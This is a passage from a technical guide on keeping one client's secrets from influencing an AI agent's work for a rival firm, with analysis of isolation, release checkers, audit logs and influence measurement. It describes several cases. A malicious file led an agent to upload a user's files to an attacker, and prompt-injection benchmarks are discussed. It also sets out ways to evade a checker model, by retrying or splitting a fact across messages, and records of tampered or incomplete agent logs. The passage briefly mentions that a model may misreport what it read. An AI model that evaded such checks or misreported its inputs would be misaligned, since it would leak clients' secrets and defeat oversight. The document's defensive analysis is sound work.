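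All four models resisted every attack in the benchmark even with the policies off. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a worse case by forcing sub-agents to follow the attackers' instructions. Up to 42 percent of the attacks then succeeded with the policies off, and none succeeded with them on.

AgentDojo mainly tests prompt injection, so these results, like Randori's, provide little evidence about whether a secret subtly influences an agent's output. In the FIDES tests, the system hid data because it was untrusted, never because it was confidential. The completion rates are also a poor guide to how many tasks would fail if the system hid confidential data instead. A firm that trusts all its client files could separate them with few of the failures that these benchmarks recorded.

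### How separated contexts join up again

A session for client B can start with an empty context and still receive client A's plan from something it loads later. The table lists common ways this happens and how to prevent them.

| Route | How A's plan could reach B's session | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Saved memory | The agent loads facts it stored while working for A | A separate memory store for each client, which other clients' sessions can't open |
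| Search index | A search returns a passage from A's files | A separate index for each client, built from approved files |
| Summaries | A new session starts from a summary of an old one | Summaries stored in the client's own folder, under the same permissions as its files |
| Caches | The system reuses an answer it prepared for A | A separate cache for each client, or none |
| Common files | A template or temporary file contains notes from A's work | A temporary folder for each session, and shared folders that sessions can read but not change |
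| Fine-tuning | The firm trains a model on its work for A | A network rule that lets B's session call only an approved model |

The operating system can block most of these routes by keeping the restricted files out of B's session. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes two ways to do this. On the company's website, Claude runs code in a container, an isolated environment whose files last only for that session. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, runs code in a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer and can open only the folders it has been given. The user can make a folder read-only. The software must also follow any shortcuts before checking whether a file is in an approved folder, because a shortcut inside that folder may point outside it.

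A new container doesn't help if the firm loads contaminated material into every one. Anthropic warns that agents keep more and more between sessions, including memories, instruction files, working folders and the saved state of scheduled tasks. It worries that an attacker's instructions could survive there, but a client's secret could too. For example, after advising A, an employee might add "check whether rivals plan to raise prices in spring" to the firm's standard instructions, and every later session would load that line. The firm should keep dated versions of its shared instructions and have someone who hasn't worked for A approve any changes that B's session will load.

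Clients need separate search indexes because filtering the results of a shared index is not enough. If the software searches every client's files and then removes the ones B may not see, those files can still affect the remaining results. Many search engines give rare words more weight, so a large set of documents about A's prices could change the ranking of B's own documents. A filter may also fail, as the Copilot bug showed, but with a separate index, B's session has no restricted results to filter out.

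Some caches store old answers and reuse them when a new question is similar enough, which could give B an answer the agent wrote for A. Others, offered by model providers, store only the calculations for a repeated piece of text. These save time without changing what the model writes, but a faster reply can reveal that someone has sent the same text before. Separate caches prevent both problems.

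A leak through fine-tuning is the hardest to reverse, because the firm can't search a trained model for A's plan and delete it. The firm should train a shared model only on material that may be used for every client the model serves. The same rule applies to staff corrections and ratings, since advisers who knew A's plan may have preferred answers that agreed with it.

Network rules have to limit both which addresses a session can reach and what it can do there. Cowork's rules correctly allowed it to contact Anthropic's own servers. But a malicious file in a user's folder contained an attacker's access key and instructions for Claude to upload the user's other files with it. The address was approved, so the files went to the attacker's account. Anthropic fixed this with a checkpoint that accepts only the session's own key. Client B's session could have a similar problem if it can contact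 a memory server that holds every client's data. The firm should give the session a key that opens only B's records.

Chat channels can also connect sessions that are otherwise separate. After a security exercise, Anthropic's staff posted a working malicious prompt in the company's Slack, and someone pointed out that internal agents read Slack. Staff then added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. An advisory firm's agents could similarly pick up A's plan from a general discussion channel.

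Isolation makes it harder for a firm to check what its agents did. Companies that evaluated Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but this isn't live monitoring. The advisory firm could record each session's files and messages outside the virtual machine, where the agent can't change the records.

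### An exposed agent in charge of a clean one

The hardest route to block is through an orchestrating agent, which divides up work and instructs other agents. If the orchestrator has read A's plan, its instructions to B's agent can derive from that plan, just as a brief from the partner who advised A could. File permissions don't help, because the instructions are supposed to cross the boundary. The orchestrator can also influence the work through the documents it supplies or its choice of which sub-agents to start.

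It can even do so without writing any new instructions. Suppose B's agent has read only public filings and recommends a price rise in half of its runs. An orchestrator that has read A's plan rejects any draft that doesn't recommend a rise, and asks for up to three drafts in all. The chance that at least one recommends a rise is

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5 percent

This is higher than the 80 percent for an agent that has itself read A's plan. Every draft came from a clean context, and each log would list only approved inputs, but the plan strongly influenced which draft B received.

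Systems that track labels can prevent this if they also cover the orchestrator. In ELBA, a program that has read A's plan carries the plan's label, and so does any sub-agent it then starts. The policy would therefore stop the sub-agent from writing to B. In FIDES and CaMeL, the planner is the orchestrator, and it stays clean as long as A's plan remains in a variable.

Without such a system, the firm should start B's session from somewhere without access to A's files. An ordinary program could start the session whenever B sends a question, using instructions the firm wrote before it received A's plan. The firm should also decide in advance how many drafts the agent will write and how to choose between them, and leave any further choice to someone who has never worked for A.

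## Deciding what may cross the boundary

The advisory firm can write client B's memo without using anything from client A's plan, so it can keep the two completely apart. Other work requires some information to cross. Ana's agent can't offer B a meeting without revealing something about a calendar that contains confidential meetings with A, and a clean team can't build a compatible product without knowing what the existing one does. In these cases someone has to decide what may pass from the exposed side to the clean side and make sure nothing else does.

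### Declassification

Computer scientists call such a deliberate release declassification. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, give the examples of a program that publishes the average of a list of secret salaries and one that checks passwords. Even a failed login reveals that the guessed password was wrong. Both programs have to violate noninterference to work.

A clean-room specification, a redacted summary and a quarantined model's answer are all declassifications. In each case, a person or program that has read the secret produces something that depends on it, and a rule or monitor lets the result through. Sabelfeld and Sands classify release policies by four questions, which apply to all three.

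| Question | Clean-room specification | Redacted summary | Quarantined model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may pass? | The functions the product needs | The text without certain details | One value of a fixed type |
| Who decides? | The monitor | The owner or a reviewer | Whoever wrote the policy |
| Where does it pass? | Through the monitor | Through the reviewer | Through the software that called the model |
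| When may it pass? | After the monitor's check | After review | After each permitted question |

A policy that addresses only one of these questions can fail. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a rule that lets a shop record four digits of a customer's credit card number with each purchase. The rule limits what the shop may record but not who picks the digits. An attacker who picks a different four digits each time will have all sixteen after four purchases.

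A policy about what may pass can be exact. It sorts the possible secrets into groups and lets the observer learn which group the real one is in, but nothing more. In the notation used earlier for noninterference, the output must satisfy

O(*p*, *s*) = O(*p*, *s′*)

whenever *s* and *s′* are in the same group. If all of A's possible plans form one group, this is ordinary noninterference. If the groups are "A plans a rise" and "A does not", B may learn that a rise is coming but not its size or date. Repeated questions make the groups smaller, as they did with CaMeL's retries.

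*MNC* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, is based on the premise that an agent with legitimate access to a record can still send more than the next task requires. Under its rules, anything derived from a record keeps the record's history and can't go to a wider audience.

The owner of the information is the safest person to authorise its release. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a labelling scheme that records the owner of each piece of data and lets only that owner release it. Under such a scheme, Ana would need A's agreement to pass part of A's plan to B, even if she thought it harmless.

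Releases are easier to check if they all go through one small piece of trusted code. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), a model may propose a value, such as a time interval or a file path, but only this code can release it. The code puts the value in a standard form, checks it, and records its source and destination. A model's free-text explanation never qualifies. *Agent libOS* (2026) also limits each approval to a single use, one sender, one recipient, one exact text, and the versions of the source documents that the agent used. The system can't control what the recipient does with the text.

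### Keeping the recipient from steering the release

Under robust declassification, an attacker can't affect what a system releases or whether it releases anything (Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*). An attacker who interferes therefore learns no more than one who only watches.

Their simplest example is a program that publishes a secret *z* if a public variable *x* is true. An attacker who can change *x* controls whether the program publishes *z*, and one who can copy another secret into *z* can make the program publish that secret instead. The salary program has a similar weakness. Someone who can edit the list could set every salary but one to zero and work out the remaining salary from the average.

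For Ana's agent, the untrusted input is B's email. If the agent answers every question of the form "is Ana free at ten on Tuesday?", B chooses which parts of her calendar to learn about, which matters even if B isn't hostile. A more robust agent would check ten fixed times each week and offer the first free one, whatever B wrote.

Strict robustness rules out some ordinary programs, such as a password check, which has to accept a guess from the person logging in. Myers and colleagues therefore define a weaker version, qualified robustness, in which the program explicitly accepts particular untrusted inputs. For example, the firm could let B choose between a 30-minute and a 60-minute meeting and ignore the rest of B's message when deciding which time to offer.

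A robust release can still be harmful. A program that emails A's plan to B every Monday is robust, because B has no influence over it.

### How much an answer can carry

The deployer can also limit the size of a release. An answer with *m* possible values carries at most log₂ *m* bits, and *k* such answers carry at most *k* log₂ *m* bits. The table compares the sizes of several releases with that of a four-digit code.

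| What passes | Possible outcomes | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| The first free time out of ten, or none | 11 | 3.5 bits |
| A choice among sixteen drafts | 16 | 4 bits |
| Ten times, each marked free or busy | 1,024 | 10 bits |
| A four-digit code | 10,000 | 13.3 bits |
| A form with twenty fields of eight options | 8²⁰ | 60 bits |

The form has room for four complete codes, even though nobody can write a sentence in it. Free text can hold far more. If a model picks each of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the limit is over 8,000 bits. These are upper limits, and an honest agent will usually reveal much less.

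In FIDES, Costa and colleagues rank answer types by how much information each can carry, with yes-or-no answers lowest, then choices from a fixed list, then free text. But they combine types in the same way as other labels, so two yes-or-no answers together still have the yes-or-no type. After twenty such answers, the planner may have received 20 bits under the label for a single bit. A deployer that wants to limit the total also has to count the answers.

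Counting outcomes overstates the leak when an answer is partly random. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues use a more exact measure, called min-capacity, in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*. It is calculated from a table with a row for each possible secret and a column for each output, where each cell holds the probability of that output given that secret. Min-capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of the largest probabilities in each column. It limits how much the output can improve someone's chance of guessing the secret in one try, whatever they believed beforehand.

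The firm's original agent recommended a price rise in 50 percent of runs without A's plan and 80 percent with it. The higher probability for each recommendation is 0.8 for a rise and 0.5 for no rise. These total 1.3, so the capacity is log₂ 1.3, or about 0.38 bits. A memo can therefore make a reader's best guess about whether the agent had read the plan at most 1.3 times as likely to be right. For a reader who began with even odds, the chance of guessing correctly would rise from 50 to 65 percent. If the plan made no difference, the total would be 1 and the capacity would be zero.

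Alvim and colleagues also proved that the limit covers related secrets. If the agent answers a question about A's advertising budget, and the budget gives a clue to the price plan, the answer can't reveal more about the plan than the capacity allows.

An agent's software could also count information as the agent reads it. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, includes a design that does this, because nobody can tell afterwards which words came from which source. The design relies on the data-processing inequality, a theorem implying that an agent's output can't contain more information about a secret than the agent took in. If an agent has read only one byte of a payroll file, nothing it writes can reveal more than 8 bits about the file.

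### Choosing without writing

An agent can convey information by choosing an option, even if it writes nothing. In the *L3M* design, an agent on the public side prepares a menu of *N* options and an agent that has read private data selects one. The selection carries at most log₂ *N* bits, however much private data the second agent has read.

The same calculation applies to the exposed executive in a clean room. The Sedona Conference suggests limiting such a person to approving or rejecting the end product. A single decision passes at most 1 bit, while picking one of sixteen clean drafts passes up to 4. An executive who sees the sixteen drafts one at a time and stops at a good one can also pass up to 4 bits, because the stopping point is a choice among sixteen. The protocol should therefore limit how often the clean team may resubmit its work. It should also forbid comments on rejected drafts,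 which could carry much more information. The commentary also suggests letting the executive give high-level guidance on what the product should be like, but this doesn't limit how much information the executive can pass.

Even a strict limit on how much information crosses the boundary can allow a large influence. The exposed orchestrator described earlier could convey at most 1.6 bits by choosing among three drafts, yet its choice increased B's chance of receiving advice to raise prices, from 50 to 87.5 percent.

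### Why one bit can be decisive

A one-bit answer to "Is the merger going ahead?" could be worth millions to an investor. But one bit about a long random password only halves the number of possible passwords, so an attacker would still have no realistic chance of guessing it.

Alvim and colleagues illustrate the difference with a list of 1,000 users, each with a random 10-bit password. A program that reveals one user's password leaks 10 bits. This raises an attacker's chance of guessing the whole list from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still practically zero, but if the attacker needs only one account, no matter whose, the chance rises from about one in a thousand to certainty. Both chances rise by the same factor, 1,024. Alvim and colleagues therefore also measure the difference between the chances before and after, and let the analyst express the attacker's gain in money. The firm could similarly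 ask how much more B would expect to earn after seeing an answer.

Two recent systems show how hard it is to choose a useful limit. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) lets a local model read private documents with help from a cloud model, which receives only the finished answer. A ledger records the most information each answer might disclose, typically 10 nats (about 14 bits). A limit of 16 nats (23 bits) barely reduced the quality of the answers, but the paper acknowledges that it is too loose to protect a short secret, and a four-digit code would easily fit within it.

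*Trident* (2026) sets limits on runs to restrict what an attacker can make an agent do. It suggests basing these limits on the agent's normal work, which gave 39 to 88 bits of what it calls influence, depending on the model. A tighter 32-bit limit would have cut the share of tasks completed under attack by 5 to 15 percentage points, according to an estimate from recorded runs. Limits of this size could stop an agent from copying out a customer database, but they wouldn't protect A's plan, because the valuable part is only a few bits long.

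### Removing names

Redaction usually removes details that identify someone, such as names and account numbers. *Customer data for AI use* (Brown, 2026) explains why this may not protect a business secret. In its hypothetical example, a manufacturer gives an AI company twenty years of equipment-failure records, and the AI company removes the names of employees and customers and the serial numbers of machines. The redacted records still show which combination of vibration, temperature and maintenance history predicts a failure three weeks ahead. A competitor would gain a great deal from learning that pattern, but little from learning that one machine failed at 3:17 on a Tuesday.

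Brown calls it a "knowledge leak" when a competitor benefits from knowledge drawn from records it has never seen. Combining many records can even make a pattern easier to find. Summaries have the same problem, because a good summary leaves out incidental details and keeps the lesson.

Removing A's name from its plan would leave "a large supplier will raise prices in March". In a market with three large suppliers, B could probably guess which one. Even if it couldn't, it would know when to expect the increase. Whoever redacts a document for the clean side therefore needs to ask what a competitor could do with the remaining text.

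### FLOWSEAL: a check outside the agent

FLOWSEAL, a defence built by Shim and colleagues, handles releases in free text, where a fixed type would be too restrictive. Before the agent starts, the owner or an automatic process registers each sensitive record's text, owner and permitted recipients. This information can come from email headers, contact lists and document permissions, so the agent doesn't have to judge what is sensitive. These details serve as the record's label, which summaries inherit.

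The agent's instructions explain how to ask an owner for consent, but the protection doesn't depend on the agent following them. An interceptor, which is ordinary code between the agent and its tools, examines every attempt to write or share something. It lets messages to trusted recipients through and stops messages to banned ones. For a message to anyone else, it looks up the sensitive records that the agent may have used and that the recipient isn't allowed to see. It sends those records and the proposed message to a separate model, the checker, which must answer SAFE or BLOCKED. The checker gives no reasons, because an explanation could reveal part of a record.

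The checker never sees the conversation, so a recipient can't persuade it that a request is routine or that the owner has already agreed. Shim and colleagues proved that no message derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient unless the checker wrongly answers SAFE. The guarantee therefore depends on how reliably the checker model judges messages.

In tests against eight sets of attacks, including false claims of consent and requests disguised as ordinary shared work, FLOWSEAL leaked between 0 and 3.3 percent of the sensitive items. On harmless tasks it succeeded 72.4 percent of the time, compared with 75.9 percent for the best of five prompt-based defences. That defence leaked between 13 and 55 percent of the items under the three attacks that Shim and colleagues designed.

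To find out which parts mattered, they removed or changed one at a time and repeated one of the attacks.

| Version of FLOWSEAL | Items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Without the special instructions to the agent | 8.8% | 74.4% |
| Without the interceptor | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Checker always answers SAFE | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| Checker always answers BLOCKED | 1.3% | 0% |

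In the last row, the agent couldn't send anything to anyone it didn't already trust, and the owners in the simulation ignored requests for consent. The labels alone were safe in this test, but the system was useful only because a model could decide that some messages were harmless.

FLOWSEAL also withholds too much when a release is proper. In a test where owners would agree to share their records if asked, it delivered 32.7 percent of the records, while the other defences delivered 61 to 86 percent. Its agent asked for consent less often.

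In a small trial with real Gmail and Notion accounts, FLOWSEAL leaked nothing, while a defence that only advised the agent leaked 34.7 percent of the items. The trial counted a leak only if a sensitive fact appeared word for word, and Shim and colleagues say paraphrase is the checker's main weakness. They also report that FLOWSEAL released a health detail that nobody had registered, and suggest an attacker might split a fact across several messages that each look harmless.

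The checker's verdicts can also vary. In one published run, it passed a vague rewrite when the agent asked for advice, then blocked the same rewrite when the agent tried to post it. A blocked agent may therefore succeed by trying again. If a checker wrongly passed 5 percent of rewrites, and each verdict were independent, an agent that tried ten times would get at least one through about 40 percent of the time, so the interceptor should limit attempts.

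The advisory firm could use a system like FLOWSEAL for Ana's mail, but it would have to change the system to trust B with B's own records and not with A's. Shim and colleagues designed FLOWSEAL for a single owner, and its interceptor doesn't check messages to trusted recipients.

It would not make an exposed agent safe to advise B, because the checker, like the model judges discussed earlier, can't determine from a memo whether A's plan changed the advice.

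### Rules, models and people as monitors

A fixed rule is the most predictable monitor. It can require that an answer be one of ten meeting times, that the recipient be on a list, and that the agent send no more than three answers a week. It applies the same checks every time, even if someone argues for an exception. It is also the only kind of monitor that can guarantee a limit in bits on what crosses the boundary. But a rule doesn't take into account what an answer means, so one that permits yes-or-no answers will pass both "yes, Ana is free" and "yes, the merger is going ahead".

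A model can recognise many paraphrases and apply a policy to free text, but it makes mistakes that are hard to predict. It must also read the secret, so any comment it sends to the clean side is another release. *Agent libOS* lets such models block a message or refer it to someone else, but never approve one on their own. This is safer than FLOWSEAL's design, in which one wrong answer from the checker can let a secret through, but it leaves more decisions to rules and people.

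A person can consider things that are not in the text, such as whether A would object or why B is asking. But a monitor who knows the secret counts as exposed in later work, as in a human clean room. People also stop reading carefully when they receive too many approval requests, which Costa and colleagues call confirmation fatigue. This may partly explain the high approval rate for Anthropic's coding agent, although most requests may well be harmless.

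In *Trident*'s tests, no attack succeeded when a user reviewed the agent's requests. Those attacks tried to make the agent take an action the user hadn't asked for, which a careful reviewer can spot. But when a secret has influenced the agent's advice, there is no unrequested action for the reviewer to notice.

The firm can reserve human review for the cases that need it. A rule alone can handle Ana's meeting times. For emails that draw on confidential files, a rule can check the recipient, a model can block obvious disclosures, and a person can decide whether to send the rest. That person should see the exact text, the recipient and the source files. They should also see any earlier releases to the same recipient, because several harmless answers may be harmful in combination. If the agent changes the text after approval, it should have to ask again.

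## What evidence can show that a secret was not used

Suppose client B raises its prices in March, and client A asks the advisory firm to show that A's plan did not influence the increase. The firm could produce a record of everything B's agent received, rerun the work with a different plan in place of A's, cite a mathematical limit on how much A's plan could have influenced the output, or ask the model what it used. Most of this evidence supports a narrower claim than the one A wants the firm to prove.

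### Showing that the secret never got in

The best evidence is a complete record of clean inputs, because the firm then doesn't have to measure influence at all. The reason is the data-processing inequality, the theorem that the *L3M* design relies on. Let *S* be A's plan, *X* everything that B's agent received, and *Y* the memo. Mutual information, written I and measured in bits, is the average amount that learning one thing tells you about another. If the agent computes *Y* only from *X* and from random numbers unrelated to *S*, then

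I(*S*; *Y*) ≤ I(*S*; *X*)

The memo can't carry more information about the plan than the agent's inputs did, however capable the model is.

The right-hand side is rarely zero. Public filings about A's costs give some clue to what A will charge, and the agent may legitimately pass that clue on to B. The firm has to show that the memo has no further connection with the plan once the approved inputs are fixed, or I(*S*; *Y* | *X*) = 0. This follows automatically if *X* is complete. If A had secretly chosen another plan while the filings stayed the same, the probability of the agent writing each possible memo would not have changed.

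The argument fails if the record leaves out any input that could depend on the plan. The record has to cover the instructions and who wrote them, documents, search results, memories, tool descriptions, messages from other agents, and the model version. It also has to cover choices made outside the context, such as who selected the documents, how many drafts the agent wrote, and which seed started the random number generator. The seed matters because someone who knows A's plan could try new seeds until the agent recommends a price rise in the memo, which amounts to choosing among drafts.

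Few firms would think to record what other requests the server was processing. In *DiFR*, a paper on checking a model's outputs, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) explain that servers process requests in batches, and that batch size affects small rounding differences. In some models, the other requests in the batch can also affect which parts of the network handle a given token. If the firm's work for A ran on the same server at the same time, it was strictly speaking an input to B's memo. The effect is probably negligible for business advice, but a firm that wants to exclude it can run B's session on separate hardware.

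### Records that an outsider can check

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that the software around the model write the log, because the model may misreport what it read, and that the log be kept where the agent can't modify it. For each document, the log should include a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if even one character does. If every log entry also contains the hash of the previous entry, an altered entry will no longer match the hash stored in the next one. The firm can send the hash of the latest entry to an outside timestamping service each day to prove that the log existed in that form by that date.

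A hash alone can reveal a short secret, because anyone can hash guesses such as "A will raise prices by 1 percent", then 2 percent, and so on until one matches. To prevent this, the firm should add a long random value to the text before hashing it, and keep that value private.

A hash chain proves that nobody changed a log after it was written, but not that the log was accurate when written. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* by altering a coding agent's software. In 14 runs the altered software left the model's reply out of the record, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not written. All 28 records passed the hash-chain check. They also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

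Records can be incomplete even if nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used research agent, left some of the model's tool calls out of its saved records in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. It had rejected the replies containing those calls, often because a reply contained several calls at once, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. The rejected calls never ran, so they didn't bring any documents into the context. But nothing in the saved records showed that anything was missing.

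Careful reading doesn't solve this. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, one model detected 49 percent of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the originals. Another detected 85 percent but flagged 42 percent of the originals. Human readers, voting in groups of three, detected 37 percent.

A second record, written by a separate program, worked much better. The program logged all traffic between the agent's software and the model, along with the processes the agent started, and the researchers compared this log with the agent's own record. On one set of runs, for which they had fixed the rules in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 unaltered records.

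The model provider would be a good second record-keeper for the advisory firm, since it receives the full context with every request and has no stake in the dispute between A and the firm. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, the provider's stored copies matched the second log exactly. *AEX* (2026) proposes that providers sign a commitment to each request and its full output, so that the customer can later prove what it sent. These receipts would show that B's brief didn't contain A's plan, but not whether the partner who wrote the brief had heard about the plan.

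A's lawyers also have no right to read B's confidential documents, which are in the same log. The firm could let an independent expert inspect the log, or show A the hashes and sources of B's files without the contents. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording agent runs, includes a cryptographic way to attest to redactions.

### Proving which program ran

The firm can also use hardware to show which software it ran. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that keeps other programs from reading or changing what runs inside it. Through remote attestation, the processor signs a statement containing the program's hash. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that such hardware will run whatever code it receives. If that code leaks A's plan by loading it into B's context, attestation will still confirm that the firm ran the program it claimed to run.

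The person checking also has to know what the hash stands for. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that a company with private code can't use attestation alone to prove that the code is trustworthy. One solution is to have a language model inspect the code inside the protected area and publish its findings with the hash, though outsiders then have to trust that model's judgement. Running a whole agent inside the protected area is also difficult, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists the large memory that models need as one obstacle. An easier first step would be to attest only the small program that opens B's files and assembles the context.

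Even with attestation and logs, the log might list 36 clean files while the memo came from a different run. Token-DiFR, developed by Karvonen and colleagues, can help detect this. A checker runs the same model on the recorded prompt with the same settings and random seed, then compares each token with the one in the output. Over 98 percent normally match, and where they differ there are usually only two or three plausible alternatives. A hidden passage about A's plan would change the probabilities and should produce more mismatches, although Karvonen and colleagues mainly tested for altered models, seeds and sampling settings.

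The check requires the model's weights, so the firm must use an open-weight model or persuade the provider to run it. Most hosted services can't be expected to reproduce an output exactly. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a model given the same prompt 1,000 times, with random sampling turned off, produced 80 different outputs. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) found that a local model handling one request at a time, with a fixed seed, did reproduce its output exactly. *LLM-42* (2026) makes a busy server's output repeatable by rechecking recent tokens and redoing any that don't match.

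In principle, the firm could keep the prompt private with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone performed a calculation correctly without revealing its inputs. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,646 seconds to prove each token for a small model. At that rate, proving a 500-token memo would take about 15 days.

### Rerunning the work with a decoy

If an agent has already read A's plan, clean records are no longer possible, but the firm can still measure the plan's effect. It reruns the task many times with the real plan and many times with a decoy, an invented plan of about the same length and format, and compares the results. A decoy is a better comparison than no plan, because a missing document may itself change what the agent does. The firm should try several decoys, including one that proposes a price cut and one unrelated to prices.

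Suppose the agent recommends a price rise in 80 of 100 runs with the real plan and in 50 of 100 with a decoy. To judge whether this could be chance, the usual test divides the difference by its standard error, calculated as if all 200 runs had the same underlying rate of 65 percent:

*z* = (0.80 − 0.50) / √(0.65 × 0.35 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 4.4

If the plan made no difference, a gap this large would occur about once in 100,000 such experiments. With ten runs of each kind, 8 recommendations against 5 is the same difference in percentage terms, but *z* is only 1.4. An exact test, which suits such a small sample better, shows that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 35 percent of the time, so these runs don't show whether the plan made a difference.

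That doesn't mean the firm has passed the test. Even if the agent recommended a rise in exactly 50 of 100 runs under both plans, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −14 to +14 percentage points. The firm should decide beforehand how large an effect would matter, then do enough runs to rule it out. About 40 runs under each plan are usually enough to detect an increase from 50 to 80 percent, but detecting an increase from 50 to 55 percent takes nearly 1,600 under each.

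Tests for disclosure need a separate calculation. If the agent discloses the plan in none of 300 runs, the true rate could still be almost 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, because a 1 percent rate would produce 300 runs without a disclosure about one time in twenty. At that rate, an agent that sends 10,000 messages a year would leak the plan about 100 times. The runs must also be independent, because 300 copies of one cached answer count as a single test.

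Counting recommendations misses influence on the rest of the memo, such as its dates or its choice of evidence. The closest published test to this one, in *Indistinguishable Agents* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2026), compares everything the recipient sees. It used pairs of shopping tasks that differed only in private details the task didn't need. In one pair, the first customer's pension fund had collapsed, while the second customer had a small side business instead. A second model, the observer, saw everything the shop saw and had to pick which of the two customers the agent was working for. Its score, called the distinguishing advantage, is 0 for guessing and 1 for always being right.

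When Qwen3-8B was the shopping agent, the observer had an advantage of 0.56, meaning it picked correctly 78 percent of the time. Even in runs where a separate judge found no disclosures, the advantage was 0.23 to 0.29. The agent had replaced private facts with vaguer statements. For example, after a customer mentioned a spouse's gender transition, the agent told the shop that the customer was "going through a personal transition".

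He and colleagues also trained the agent to complete its tasks while giving the observer as little evidence as possible. On a harder set of tasks, the advantage fell from 0.81 to 0.03, and the agent completed more of the tasks. A rival method that penalised leaks only in search queries left the advantage at 0.86, because the agent leaked through its messages to the shop's assistant instead.

A low advantage shows only that these observers failed, since a better one might succeed. The advantage can also grow when an observer sees several outputs. One recommendation from the advisory firm's exposed agent gives an observer an advantage of 0.30. If B received recommendations on four separate questions, each with the same 80 to 50 split, the advantage would be 0.51.

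A decoy test also provides evidence only about the cases the firm tested. An agent that ignores A's price plan when advising on prices may still use A's hiring plan when advising on wages. A new version of the model may behave differently, so the firm has to repeat the tests after every update.

### Using a decoy to test the wall

Decoys are more useful for checking a clean session, because the firm can compare inputs instead of outputs. It copies its whole system for testing, replaces A's plan with a decoy everywhere in the copy, and starts B's session in both systems with everything else fixed. It then compares the hashes of everything that reaches B's agent. If A's plan can't influence those inputs, the hashes will match.

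Any unexplained difference needs investigation, and one is enough to show a leak. For instance, the same public filings might arrive in a different order because a shared search index still contains A's documents. The test needs no statistics if the software that assembles the context is deterministic. It also covers routes that rerunning only the model would miss, such as an orchestrating agent that has read the plan. But it can't detect what people at the firm tell each other, or leaks that occur only under conditions the test didn't create.

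### Finding which part of a context mattered

Reruns can show how a model usually behaves, but A may care only about the memo that B received. Context attribution methods estimate how much each part of a context contributed to a particular output. The basic one is the leave-one-out test, which calculates how much less likely the model would have been to write the finished memo without a particular document.

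Removing documents or tokens one at a time is expensive for a long context. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, show how to estimate the effects of all *n* possible removals without making *n* separate calculations. For an error of about ε, their method needs on the order of

√(log(1/ε)) / ε

evaluations of the model, however long the context is. For an error of 0.01, this is a few hundred, ignoring constant factors. They also prove that no method of this general kind can do substantially better. The result depends on an assumption called stability, which limits how strongly the parts of the context can interact. Their experiments with Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, were consistent with it. Faster methods in common use have no such accuracy guarantee.

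Even a correct leave-one-out score can mislead when documents overlap. Suppose the context contains A's plan and an email that repeats its main points. Removing only one of them may not change the output, because the agent can rely on the other, so both would seem unused. The firm should instead remove the plan and every document derived from it together, which requires knowing which documents those are.

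Agents that work through many steps are harder to analyse. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces an output back through a conversation to the event where its information first appeared. On two benchmarks, methods based on attention, the model's internal weighting of its input, found 82 to 94 percent of the original sources, and a method based on removing text found 76 to 85 percent. These tools can help find where a leak came from, but they all missed at least 6 percent of sources, so failing to trace an output to A's plan is only weak evidence that the plan wasn't a source.

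A model whose citations came with a guarantee would be better. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models*, study a condition close to what the firm needs. Whenever the model doesn't credit a document, its output must have nearly the same probabilities as if the document had been absent. If B's memo didn't credit A's plan, the firm could then say the model was almost as likely to write the same memo without the plan.

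They show that a model can satisfy the condition perfectly for every token and still violate it for the whole text. To adapt their example, suppose the agent first writes "raise" or "hold" with equal probability, whether or not it has A's plan. After "hold", it always credits the plan. After "raise", it credits the plan half the time, and otherwise continues just as it would without the plan. Each step satisfies the condition, but every memo that doesn't credit the plan recommends a raise, while only half would if the plan were absent.

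Adding correct credits to an existing model from outside isn't practical either. Cohen and Zhang prove that, in the worst case, the number of queries grows exponentially with the length of the output unless the system credits documents far more often than necessary.

### Putting a limit on influence

Differential privacy limits how much one part of the input can change the probability of any result. Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-Fusion*, give the standard definition. A random process *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two inputs *D* and *D′* that differ only in the protected part, and any set of outputs *E*,

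P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *E*) ≤ e^ε P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *E*) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If both are zero, the protected part has no influence on the output.

The exposed agent advises against a price rise in 50 percent of runs without A's plan and 20 percent of runs with it, a difference of a factor of 2.5. The rates at which it recommends a rise differ by a factor of 1.6. With δ = 0, ε must cover the larger factor, so the smallest possible ε is ln 2.5, or about 0.92.

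DP-Fusion enforces such a limit while the model writes. For each token, it calculates the model's probabilities with and without the sensitive text, then mixes the two so that the result stays close to the probabilities without it. In the price example, with a limit of ε = 0.1, the firm could give the exposed agent's probabilities a weight of about 16 percent. With that mixture, the model would recommend a rise in about 55 percent of runs instead of 80 percent.

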